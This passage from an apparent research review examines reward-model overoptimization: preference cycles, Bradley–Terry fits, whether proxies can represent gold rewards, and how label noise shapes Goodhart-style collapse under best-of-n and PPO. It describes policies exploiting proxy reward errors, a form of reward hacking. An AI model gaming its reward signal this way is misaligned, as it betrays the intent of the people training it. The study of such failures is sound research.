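The Bradley–Terry model also requires the log-odds to sum to zero around every loop, such as *A* to *B* to *C* and back to *A*. Uniform flips break this rule without reversing any majority. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that the rule is sufficient as well as necessary, so whenever it holds, some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities.

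### How human preferences can form cycles

One person can produce a cycle by weighing several attributes. Suppose three responses rank as follows:

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *A* | *B* | *C* |
| Clarity | *B* | *C* | *A* |
| Brevity | *C* | *A* | *B* |

If somebody always picks the response that is better on more attributes, their preferences can form a cycle. They might choose *A* over *B* for accuracy and brevity, *B* over *C* for accuracy and clarity, and *C* over *A* for clarity and brevity. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment based on this rule. Students chose between medical options that differed in the risk of immediate death, extra years of life and days with migraine, and the researchers set the values so that following the rule would produce a cycle.

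*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses a similar idea to make cyclic training data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on four criteria. The researchers changed the criterion from one comparison to the next, which gave them four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. Because they constructed these cycles, the datasets don't measure how often people's choices are cyclic.

If each row is one voter's ranking, the same table also describes a disagreement between three people. Two of the three prefer *A* to *B*, two prefer *B* to *C*, and two prefer *C* to *A*. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) gives a version in which each person assigns every response a numerical score. Three gold models that vote on each pair could therefore produce a cycle, but averaging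 their scores could not.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. For three responses, they estimate that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings are cyclic, which is a share of hypothetical populations, not a measured rate. They also prove that, if voters draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This need not mean that cycles are common, because a thousand responses contain 166 million triples and a single cyclic one is enough to satisfy the theorem.

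Limited attention can make the probabilities inconsistent without reversing any majority. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the true reward gap multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus a term for influences such as presentation order. Equal attention across pairs only rescales the reward gaps, as a temperature would, but if attention varies, the log-odds for A over C may no longer equal the sum of those for A over B and B over C.

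Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. *C* is a copy of *B* with an obvious mistake, so people choose *B* over *C* 88% of the time. *A*'s advantages take careful checking to notice, so people choose it over either of the others only 60% of the time. These probabilities come from one of Xing's examples. The log-odds of *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A* sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, but under a Bradley–Terry model they would sum to zero. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.98 for *A*, 1.11 for *B* and 0 for *C*. The fit ranks *B* above *A*, although a majority prefers *A* to *B*.

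Labels sampled from a gold model can't imitate this, because pairs with the same margin always have the same probability. Some evidence suggests that people's sensitivity does vary. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between them. Judging angles is much simpler than judging text, though.

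### The best reward depends on the sampled pairs

What does a proxy learn from the three-voter cycle? Call the fitted scores *a*, *b* and *c*, and suppose the three pairs are equally common. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted win rates add up to its actual ones. For *A*, which beats *B* 2/3 of the time and *C* 1/3 of the time, this means

$$\sigma(a-b)+\sigma(a-c)=\tfrac23+\tfrac13=1$$

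The conditions for *B* and *C* have the same form. Equal scores satisfy all three, since ½ + ½ = 1, and because the loss is convex, no other scores do. The best proxy therefore gives every response the same score and has a loss of 0.693, equal to that of a model that has learned nothing. A model that compares pairs directly could reach 0.637.

The fit changes if some responses are more common than others. The table shows the best-fitting scores when both responses in a pair come independently from a policy with the given mix of responses.

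| Policy's mix of *A*, *B*, *C* | Score of *A* | Score of *B* | Score of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

In each of the last two rows, the response that beats the most common response gets the top score. The voters are the same throughout.

Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. If the best Bradley–Terry fit for one policy gets any pair's probability wrong, some other policy that produces the same responses in different proportions has a different best reward. The proof uses the fact that the best fit matches each response's average win rate against the policy's own output. Suppose the fit overstates how often *A* beats *B*. If *B* becomes more common, the predicted average for *A* becomes too high, so the old scores are no longer the best fit. The theorem doesn't require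 a cycle in the majority preferences, so it also covers the attention example.

This matters for overoptimization because optimization changes the mix of responses. A proxy trained on responses from the policy in the second row predicts that *C* beats *B* 72% of the time, although two voters in three prefer *B*. The mistake affects only 6% of the pairs of different responses in the training data. Optimizing against this proxy makes *C* more common, and at the third row's mix, the same mistake affects 47% of such pairs. A proxy retrained on the new outputs would favour *B*, and further rounds of optimization and retraining could go around the cycle indefinitely.

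A single-score gold model can't reproduce this failure. With Bradley–Terry sampling, the gold scores divided by *T* fit every pair, so they remain the best reward whatever the policy produces. A proxy too small to represent the gold scores may still learn different rewards depending on which pairs it is trained on, but it always has a fixed gold ranking to approximate, whereas the three-voter cycle has no such ranking.

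### Cycle rates in language model judges

Researchers have measured cycles most directly in language model judges, which can easily compare all three pairs in a triple. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) had judges compare several models' responses to the same instructions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0–8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 20.9–22.9%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

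Much of this, but not all, comes from position bias. The order of the responses affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where order didn't change any of its verdicts. Its cycles were most common when the three models were similarly good. When Xu and colleagues averaged its verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

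In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when judging long answers to questions. They asked for each verdict three times and used the majority, which should remove much of the random variation. They also class some triples as untestable, such as those where one answer wins the first two comparisons. If their percentages exclude those triples, coin flips would give a violation rate of 50% instead of 25%.

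These judges date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. The rates still show that a gold model that outputs a verdict instead of a score, like the one Raychev and colleagues used, isn't guaranteed to be transitive.

### The evidence from human votes

Many human preference datasets can't reveal cycles. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked several responses at once, so all the pairs taken from one ranking are consistent with each other. Most of the 1.3 million labels that Jahan and colleagues collected come from Reddit and Stack Exchange and follow a rule that is also transitive, under which a comment is preferred to another if it appeared later and still got a higher score.

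The best available test uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses from two language models. Xing kept the pairs of models with at least 100 votes, excluding ties, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The analysis uses a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, which is a different measure from the percentage of triples that form cycles.

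To find out how much of the 4.2% was noise, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these sets, and only 0.8% of the sets reached the observed 4.2%. The excess is probably real, but it is small and depends somewhat on how ties are treated. Counting each tie as half a win raised the *p*-value from 0.008 to 0.06. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), analyzed 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and found rankings that mostly agreed with the site's own, along with a cycle among three low-ranked models.

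The excess Xing found was largest on coding prompts, which would fit the attention theory, but it was absent on mathematical prompts, which are presumably also hard to judge. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also explain the excess.

Pooling comparisons over prompts can produce cycles between models even if a single score decides every comparison. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the first policy's responses score 2, 4 and 9, the second's score 1, 6 and 8, and the third's score 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings. A scalar gold model could therefore reproduce a cycle between models, and the Chatbot Arena result doesn't show that people have cyclic preferences among responses to any one prompt.

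### Telling cycles from changeable preferences

People often change their answers when they see the same pair again, so identifying a real cycle requires repeated choices. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticize another group's study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, for classifying people as intransitive with an index that wasn't based on a model of choice. In their commentary, they reclassified the study's participants using two standard definitions.

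Weak stochastic transitivity applies the ordinary rule to majorities: if *A* usually beats *B* and *B* usually beats *C*, then *A* should beat *C* at least half the time. The mixture model instead assumes that each choice follows one of several transitive rankings, drawn at random. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives its main condition, which must hold for every ordering of the three options:

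$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-P(A\succ C)\le 1$$

The majorities in the three-voter cycle violate the first definition but just satisfy the second, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who always chose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A* would violate both. The first definition matters more for reward modelling, because no single score can match cyclic majorities, even if every ranking behind them is coherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the mixture idea to language models' own choices, where several coherent orderings can look like a cycle when pooled.

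By these stricter tests, individual people's preferences seem mostly transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people chose between artworks, brands and gambles, with each pair repeated 15 times. Most participants' choices fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity. The review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations as relatively scarce. Long responses may be harder to compare consistently than artworks or gambles, so violations could be more common for language model outputs.

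### If cycles are rare

If real cycles are rare, transitivity can explain only a little of any difference between synthetic and human labels. The Chatbot Arena data support this view. After correcting for sampling noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. An error of about two percentage points in each predicted win rate would cause roughly the same loss. In the three-voter cycle, the loss is 0.082 bits, about 60 times as much.

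Attempts to model cycles directly have also brought modest gains. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry score gap and reports a 1.23% improvement on RewardBench 2 with a 2-billion-parameter model. The paper highlights the model's results on ties, so the gain may not come from cyclic preferences.

The average could still understate how common cycles are, because cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out when votes are pooled. The judges' results also suggest that cycles are most common among responses of similar quality, such as the top candidates in best-of-*n*. To measure this, the same people would have to compare every pair among a few top-scoring responses to one prompt, several times each.

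## Whether the proxy can represent the gold reward

A proxy may fail to fit its labels even when the underlying preferences contain no cycles. A single gold score produces no cycles, so some set of scores always fits its argmax or sampled labels. But a proxy is a neural network of limited size and may have no parameter setting that produces those scores, or even their order. The gold reward is realizable when such a setting exists. If gold rewards are usually realizable and human preferences are not, synthetic labels are easier to learn even when both kinds are equally noisy.

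### Three sources of error

Suppose we test a trained proxy on new pairs, with labels from the same source as its training data. Its average loss is the sum of three parts:

$$L(\hat r) = \underbrace{L_{\min}}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{L(r^*) - L_{\min}}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(\hat r) - L(r^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Here *r̂* is the trained proxy, *r*\* is the best reward function the proxy can produce with any parameter setting, and *L*<sub>min</sub> is the loss of a model that predicts the true label probabilities. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) defines *r*\* and the estimation error this way for small reward models that score a fixed numerical summary of the text.

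Because the labels are noisy, no model can reduce the expected loss to zero. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, the lowest possible loss is 0.54 at *T* = 1, compared with 0.693 for a model that predicts 50% for every pair.

What counts as noise depends on the proxy's input. If an annotator picks the shorter answer because they are tired, the effect is noise, since the tiredness can't be inferred from the two texts. If an annotator looks up a date and rejects the answer that has it wrong, the choice does follow from the texts, so a proxy too small to store such facts makes an approximation error.

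More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error, so experimenters can separate the two by varying the size of the dataset. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a standard formula for the loss of a language model with *N* parameters and *D* words or word pieces of training text:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

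The other letters are positive constants, fitted to many training runs. *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> shrinks only as the model grows, *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> only as the dataset grows, and *E* stays constant. If we fitted the same formula to reward models trained on human labels, *E* would include label noise and any misfit from preference cycles, which no network that outputs a single score can remove.

### Which parts each labelling rule removes

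| Labels | Label noise | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax, no ties | Zero | Zero if some proxy orders every pair correctly |
| Sampled | Above zero | Zero if some proxy matches every gold gap divided by *T* |
| Soft | No random noise | Same condition as for sampled labels |
| Argmax with random flips | Above zero | Above zero, because no scores fit |
| Human | Above zero, size uncertain | Unknown |

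With argmax labels, the loss approaches zero as the proxy's scores grow but never reaches it. With soft labels, the cross-entropy loss in the worked example cannot fall below 0.54, but this floor is a known constant that an experimenter can subtract.

Random flips leave even an unlimited network with an approximation error. With three responses and a flip rate of 25%, the best possible scores have a loss of 0.575, of which 0.562 is label noise and only 0.013 is approximation error. Labelling near-ties as 0.5 can also produce labels that no scores fit, because near-ties are not transitive.

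No labelling rule eliminates estimation error, because the proxy has to generalize from a finite set of pairs. Sampling and flipping labels increase the error, and soft labels reduce it.

### The right order or the right scores

To fit argmax labels exactly, a proxy only has to rank responses in the same order as the gold reward. This is a weaker condition than matching the gold probabilities, because a proxy can have the right order and still give the wrong probabilities.

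For example, suppose the gold score is the square of the number of correct facts in a response, so responses with 0, 1 and 2 correct facts score 0, 1 and 4. Suppose also that the proxy can only multiply the number of correct facts by a constant. The gold reward is realizable with argmax labels, because any positive constant gets every label right. It is not realizable with labels sampled at *T* = 1. The second response then beats the first 73% of the time and the third beats the second 95% of the time, but the proxy has to give both pairs the same probability. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives each of these two pairs a probability of about 85%.

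Argmax labels can be harder to match than sampled labels for a proxy that is only nearly right. Suppose that in the worked example the proxy's score gaps differ from the gold gaps by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The proxy misorders about 2% of pairs, nearly all of them very close. Its extra loss on labels sampled at *T* = 1 is only about 0.001, because a sampled label for a close pair is nearly a coin flip. Small proxies are never exactly right, so this second comparison may matter more in practice.

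### Why a gold model may be easier to represent than a person

If the proxy has the same architecture and size as the gold model, it can represent the gold reward exactly, because the gold model's own parameters reproduce it. The proxies in most experiments are smaller, so this argument doesn't apply directly. But the gold reward is still computed from the text alone, in one pass through a transformer, the standard type of language model. A person judging the same answer can also run the code in it, look up a claim or think for ten minutes.

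A gold model trained on human labels has also missed part of what it was meant to learn, so its scores reflect only the patterns that a network of its size could extract from its training data. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of their own labellers' choices, and any regularities they missed in the other 28% are absent from the labels they generate. The proxy therefore has to learn only what another network has already learned, which seems the strongest reason to expect a smaller approximation error with synthetic labels than with human ones.

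The gold and proxy models also often come from the same model family. Gao and colleagues built all their reward models on the GPT-3 architecture, and Raychev and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 models throughout. Similar pretraining could give the two models similar internal features and perhaps similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limit of the synthetic setting.

Wang and colleagues partly tested the family effect. Their two gold models are based on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and their proxies come from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each proxy's scores correlated about equally with those of both gold models, and the two correlations differed by at most 0.03. However, all the proxies trained on labels from the average of the two gold models, so the experiment doesn't show how well a proxy would fit labels from only the gold model in its own family.

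The choice of base model mattered far more. With 20,000 training pairs, the Qwen proxy predicted 86.6% of held-out gold labels, the Llama proxy 79.7% and the OLMo proxy 78.6%. With 3,000 pairs, the Qwen proxy reached 79.5%, about the same as the Llama proxy with 20,000. The Qwen proxy was somewhat larger, with 1.7 billion parameters against about 1 billion, but the nearly sevenfold difference in data suggests that pretraining had already taught it much of what the gold models reward.

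### Making the gold model too large to match

Experimenters choose large gold models partly because a gold reward that the proxy could easily match would be unrealistic. Coste and colleagues explain that the size gap between proxy and gold models imitates a real setting in which human preferences are "too complex to be captured by a neural network" of finite capacity.

| Experiment | Gold model | Proxies | Gold size ÷ proxy size | Proxy accuracy on held-out gold labels |
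|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 2 to 2,000 | Reported as loss |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 7M, 44M and 1.3B | 5 to 1,000 | 60–75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two of 8B | 1B to 1.7B | 5 to 8 | 79–87% with 20,000 pairs |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B | 0.6B to 14B | 2 to 53 | 83.2% for the best 4B model |

The accuracies come from different data, and Wang and colleagues removed the closest pairs, which raises their accuracy slightly, but none of these proxies comes close to reproducing the gold labels. On this evidence, synthetic labels are not easy to reproduce in absolute terms.

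Low accuracy alone does not show that a proxy cannot represent the gold reward. Coste and colleagues give a single accuracy range for all their proxies and do not separate the experiments that had 25% of the labels flipped. If the test labels included the flips, a proxy that ordered every pair correctly would score only 75%, and a measured accuracy of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of 70%. Too little data could also explain much of the shortfall.

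Gao and colleagues varied both the size of the proxy and the number of comparisons, and found that the amount of data can have a large effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy had a loss close to that of random guessing. With more, all the proxies improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Since the same networks did better with more data, the near-chance loss was mostly estimation error. A proxy with 3 billion parameters can presumably represent the gold reward much more closely than one with 3 million, but it did not need substantially less data to improve on near-chance loss. The researchers caution that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings, so it may be peculiar to their setup.

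The proxy may also need to be above a minimum size. Gao and colleagues trained two further proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, found that their accuracy was near chance, and excluded them. Networks this small probably had too little capacity to process the responses, let alone evaluate them.

Wang and colleagues' results show a more specific failure. They asked their policies factual questions, with the user sometimes suggesting a wrong answer. Responses that followed the wrong suggestion received gold scores 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than other responses. The proxies scored the two groups about the same, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18. The 8-billion-parameter gold models therefore penalize factual errors that the smaller proxies miss. Preference data teaches a model few new facts, so the proxies' lack of knowledge is a likely cause. But these proxies trained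 on relatively few pairs, 3,000 for the Qwen proxy, and might not have learned how heavily to weight correctness.

### When a small network can imitate a large one

Training a proxy on gold labels is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Researchers have long studied how much a small student can copy, but usually with richer targets than one binary label per pair.

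*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) trained small image classifiers on the outputs of larger ones. The student of the largest teacher matched its teacher least closely and was the least accurate. The paper attributes this to the student's limited capacity, which leaves it no parameter setting that matches the largest teacher well. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) describes the same pattern in language models and calls it "large teacher, poor student".

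A theoretical analysis in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) suggests how a proxy can fail to represent the gold reward. When a binary classifier is trained on a teacher's labels, the data contain information about some part of the difference between teacher and student, and a small student can learn only the portion it can represent. More examples of the rest don't help. If a gold model rewards both politeness and valid proofs, a tiny proxy might learn to reward politeness but never validity, however many proofs it is trained on.

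The teacher's training matters as well as its size. Busbridge and colleagues distilled language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher became more capable. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's final loss only through the teacher's own loss. A large but poorly trained gold model may therefore be no harder to imitate than a smaller, better-trained one, so the ratio of parameter counts is at best a rough guide to whether the proxy can imitate the gold model.

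A student can also fail to copy a teacher that it could represent perfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture and size as its teacher, so some setting of the student's weights would match the teacher exactly. A small student network for reading handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images, but a deeper one for sorting photographs into 100 classes agreed on fewer than 80%, even with extra training images.

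To find the cause, the researchers measured agreement on the training images themselves. A similar student agreed with its teacher on 79% of them after 300 passes over the data and 83% after 5,000. When the student started from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's own, agreement came close to 100% if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%, but a share of 25% or less did not help. A perfect solution existed, but ordinary training didn't find it. This adds an optimization error to the three-part sum, where it would otherwise be counted as estimation error. It also weakens the conclusion of *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, because a student's failure to imitate a large teacher doesn't prove that it lacks the capacity.

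This problem is probably less severe for reward models, because they start from pretrained language models instead of random parameters. Still, even when the proxy can represent the gold reward, training may not find a good fit. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a close fit to the teacher doesn't always help with the real task. In an overoptimization experiment, the gold model defines the task, so fitting it closely and doing well on the task are the same thing.

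### Comparing the fit to human and gold labels

Raychev and colleagues report two numbers that seem to show directly that gold labels are easier to predict than human ones. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model agreed with 79% of the labels derived from Reddit votes on 1,000 pairs of stories. A 4-billion-parameter proxy agreed with 83.2% of the gold model's labels on the same pairs.

Several other differences could explain the gap of 4.2 points:

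- **Training method.** The gold model learned by supervised training to answer A or B immediately. The proxy learned by reinforcement learning and wrote out its reasoning first. Two other ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model to reason gave 60.7% and 64.7%, barely above the 60.0% it scored before any training. The choice of method therefore changes accuracy by far more than 4 points.
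- **Training data.** The gold model trained on 21,000 pairs, and the proxies on a different set of about 21,800 from the same collection.
- **Type of human label.** Nobody compared the stories in a pair directly. The label records which story got more votes, and votes also depend on things outside the text, such as when a story appeared. The dataset's filters can correct for this only partly.

Label noise alone could explain the difference. If a model correctly predicts the noise-free order of 83.2% of pairs and random errors flip 6.3% of the labels, its measured accuracy is 79%. The comparison is therefore equally consistent with gold labels being easier to represent and with their only being less noisy.

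A fairer test is to fit the same network to human and model-generated labels for the same texts. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis et al., 2024) did this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on two datasets. In the first, people and GPT-3 judged which of two sentences sounded more positive or more negative. RoBERTa was 49% accurate on the human labels and 66% on GPT-3's. In the second, people and language models compared answers to factual questions, and RoBERTa was more accurate on the human labels (80%) than on the models' (75%).

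Das and colleagues conclude that machine preferences "may be easier for models to learn", but their highest accuracy was on human labels, and the second dataset is built on only 50 questions. Their more useful finding is that GPT-3's choices, unlike human choices, correlated with a simple score based on emotionally loaded words. This helps explain the first result, because a labelling function that relies on individual words is easier for a small network to represent. But GPT-3 was following instructions and had not been trained on human comparisons for this task, so a gold reward model might rely less on individual words.

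### An experiment to isolate realizability

None of these comparisons holds label noise fixed, so a better fit to gold labels could mean either cleaner labels or a simpler reward. An experimenter could control for noise by collecting two independent human votes on every pair, then setting the gold model's temperature so that two sampled labels agree as often as two people do. They would then train two copies of the same proxy with the same method, one on a single human vote per pair and the other on a single sampled label per pair.

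Squared error is a convenient measure for this test. If a label *y* is 1 with probability *p* and the proxy predicts *q*, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-q)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the label noise. Two independent votes on the same pair disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average noise is half the disagreement rate. If two people disagree on 27% of pairs, the noise is 0.135. If a proxy then has a squared error of 0.18 on human labels, the remaining 0.045 is not label noise.

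The next step is to repeat the training with more and more pairs. As the estimation error shrinks towards zero, the remainder settles at the approximation error plus any optimization error. If it settles higher for human votes than for sampled labels, the gold reward is easier for that proxy to represent than the human preferences are, and the difference measures by how much. Larger proxies would then show whether the remainder for human votes comes from limited capacity or from cycles in the votes, since only error from limited capacity should fall as the proxy grows.

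A second experiment could vary realizability without involving people. It would train a model with the proxy's architecture to imitate a large gold model, then use each as a gold model. The small one is realizable because it shares the proxy's architecture, and the two would rank most pairs the same way. If *T* were set to give equal agreement rates, any remaining difference in how well fresh proxies fit the two sets of labels would come mostly from how hard each reward is to represent. Starting some of the proxies partway towards the small gold model's parameters, as Stanton and colleagues did, would show how much of the error is due to a failure of training.

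## How the labelling rule changes measured overoptimization

Noisier labels lead to larger errors in the proxy's scores. Optimizing for high proxy scores then selects more of these errors, so the policy gains less gold score. Whether the gold score also peaks earlier, or falls at all, depends on the kind of error.

### Selecting on independent noise

In the simplest model that Gao and colleagues consider, the proxy score *X̂* is the gold score *X* plus an independent random error *Z*. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score *x̂* is

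$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula also holds approximately for other errors, as long as they stay within a very narrow range.

Suppose *X* and *Z* each have mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction is then ½, so a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error variance is 0.25 instead, the expected gold score is 3.2.

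With the same number of comparisons, a flip rate of 25% makes the variance of a proxy's estimation error about four times as large. If all of a proxy's error came from estimation, flips could raise the error variance from 0.25 to 1 and lower the proxy's accuracy on pairs from 85% to 75%. The table shows the average gold score of the response that best-of-*n* selects.

| *n* | Perfect proxy | Error variance 0.25 | Error variance 1 | Proxy score at error variance 1 |
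|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 2.72 | 5.45 |

Raising the error variance from 0.25 to 1 reduces the gain by 21% at every *n*, but the gold score still rises as *n* increases. The fraction in the formula is positive for any values of the two variances, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score.

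The curves Gao and colleagues measured do fall, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. They call its effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They associate this effect with a lower α in their scaling law. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

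### A lower slope brings the peak forward

Independent noise can still move the peak of a curve that falls for another reason. The best-of-*n* curve, *d*(α − β*d*), peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at *d* = 2, which takes about 147 draws, with a gain of 1.

If noise lowers α by 21% and leaves β unchanged, the peak moves from 147 draws to about 32 (*d* = 1.58), and the gain at the peak drops to 0.62. Overoptimization then begins earlier, although the added noise could not have caused a decline by itself. If an increase in β moved the peak to the same place, the gain would be 0.79. An experimenter therefore needs both the position and the height of the peak to tell which coefficient the noise changed.

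### Rare large errors

Whether independent noise can make the gold score fall depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a policy that keeps only responses with a proxy score above some threshold. If large errors become rare quickly enough and the gold score has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the expected gold score without limit. But if the errors have a much heavier tail than the gold scores, the expected gold score eventually returns to the initial policy's average, because a very high proxy score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a good response.

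The gold score can fall as best-of-n samples more responses, even when the proxy's errors are limited in size. Suppose the gold scores have a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exactly right, except that it overrates a random 1% of responses by 10 points. Best-of-10 raises the average gold score by 1.39, because most batches contain no overrated response. Best-of-100 raises it by only 1.09, because 63% of batches contain at least one overrated response, and the proxy nearly always picks one when it is present. Best-of-1,000 raises it by 1.50, because a typical batch contains about ten overrated responses and the proxy picks the best of them.

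The average gold score in this example never drops below its starting level. When errors are independent of quality, a better response is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, whatever the distribution of the errors. So if optimization makes a policy worse than when it started, the proxy's errors must depend on the quality of the response.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model's scores for random text looked roughly normal. The other's scores looked roughly normal for text from a chat model but were harder to classify for random text. The results suggest that the models' errors have light tails too, but the researchers caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

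Errors caused by label noise are unlikely to be fully independent across responses, because flipped labels change the proxy's parameters and the resulting errors follow features of the text. If chance flips make long answers win slightly too often, the proxy overrates long answers in general, and a policy can then produce answers far longer than any in the training data. Label noise could therefore raise β as well as lower α.

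### The same pipeline with and without flips

In an early comparison with open models, Coste and colleagues trained proxies on 46,000 gold-labelled pairs with 0%, 25% or 35% of the labels flipped. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy using either best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 draws (about 8.4 nats) or 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the main experiments, each condition had five 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in random seed.

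Without flips, overoptimization was hard to see in the best-of-*n* results. When Coste and colleagues reproduced the earlier best-of-*n* curves for different proxy and dataset sizes, they used 25% flips to make the effect visible within 12,500 draws. Some single proxies did overoptimize without flips, though not the one with the highest validation loss. These proxies had the same training data, so the random seed alone can determine whether a proxy overoptimizes. Comparing labelling rules with one proxy per rule therefore gives only weak evidence.

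The researchers also combined the five proxies into an ensemble in three ways: taking their average score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Under best-of-*n*, averaging prevented overoptimization when no labels were flipped but not when 25% were. The other two methods prevented it in both cases.

Compared with the average single proxy, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with no labels flipped and up to about 75% with 25% of the labels flipped. Each percentage is relative to the single proxy's score, which noise presumably lowers, so the larger percentage may not reflect a larger absolute gain. For example, increases from 1.0 to 1.3 and from 0.4 to 0.7 both add 0.3, but the first is a 30% improvement and the second is 75%.

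The win rates with and without label flips are much closer. Under best-of-*n*, responses chosen with the disagreement penalty beat those chosen by single proxies 57.2% of the time without flips and 58.2% with them. Under PPO, the win rates were 60.2% and 63.0%. Each difference is about one standard deviation of the win rates against the five single proxies, so neither is clear evidence that ensembles help more when labels are noisy.

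Flipping 25% of the labels also made the ensemble members disagree more, so the variance between their scores was much higher at the start of PPO. When the policy optimized the average score, this variance grew almost threefold without flips and about 2.5-fold with them. The disagreement penalty limited the growth with flips to about 20%. The variance understates the damage from noise, because all five proxies learned from the same flipped labels and probably share some of the resulting errors.

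Label noise also changed how much regularization PPO needed. For the averaged ensemble, the best KL penalty was 0.01 without flips and 0.1 with 25% of labels flipped. A single proxy trained on the flipped labels needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which lowered the gold score a lot. The two cautious ensembles needed only 0.01, with no notable drop in gold score. Ensembles still helped when 35% of labels were flipped.

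### Is noise equivalent to having less data?

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. If the idea extends to label noise, flipping labels should have the same effect as removing some of the data.

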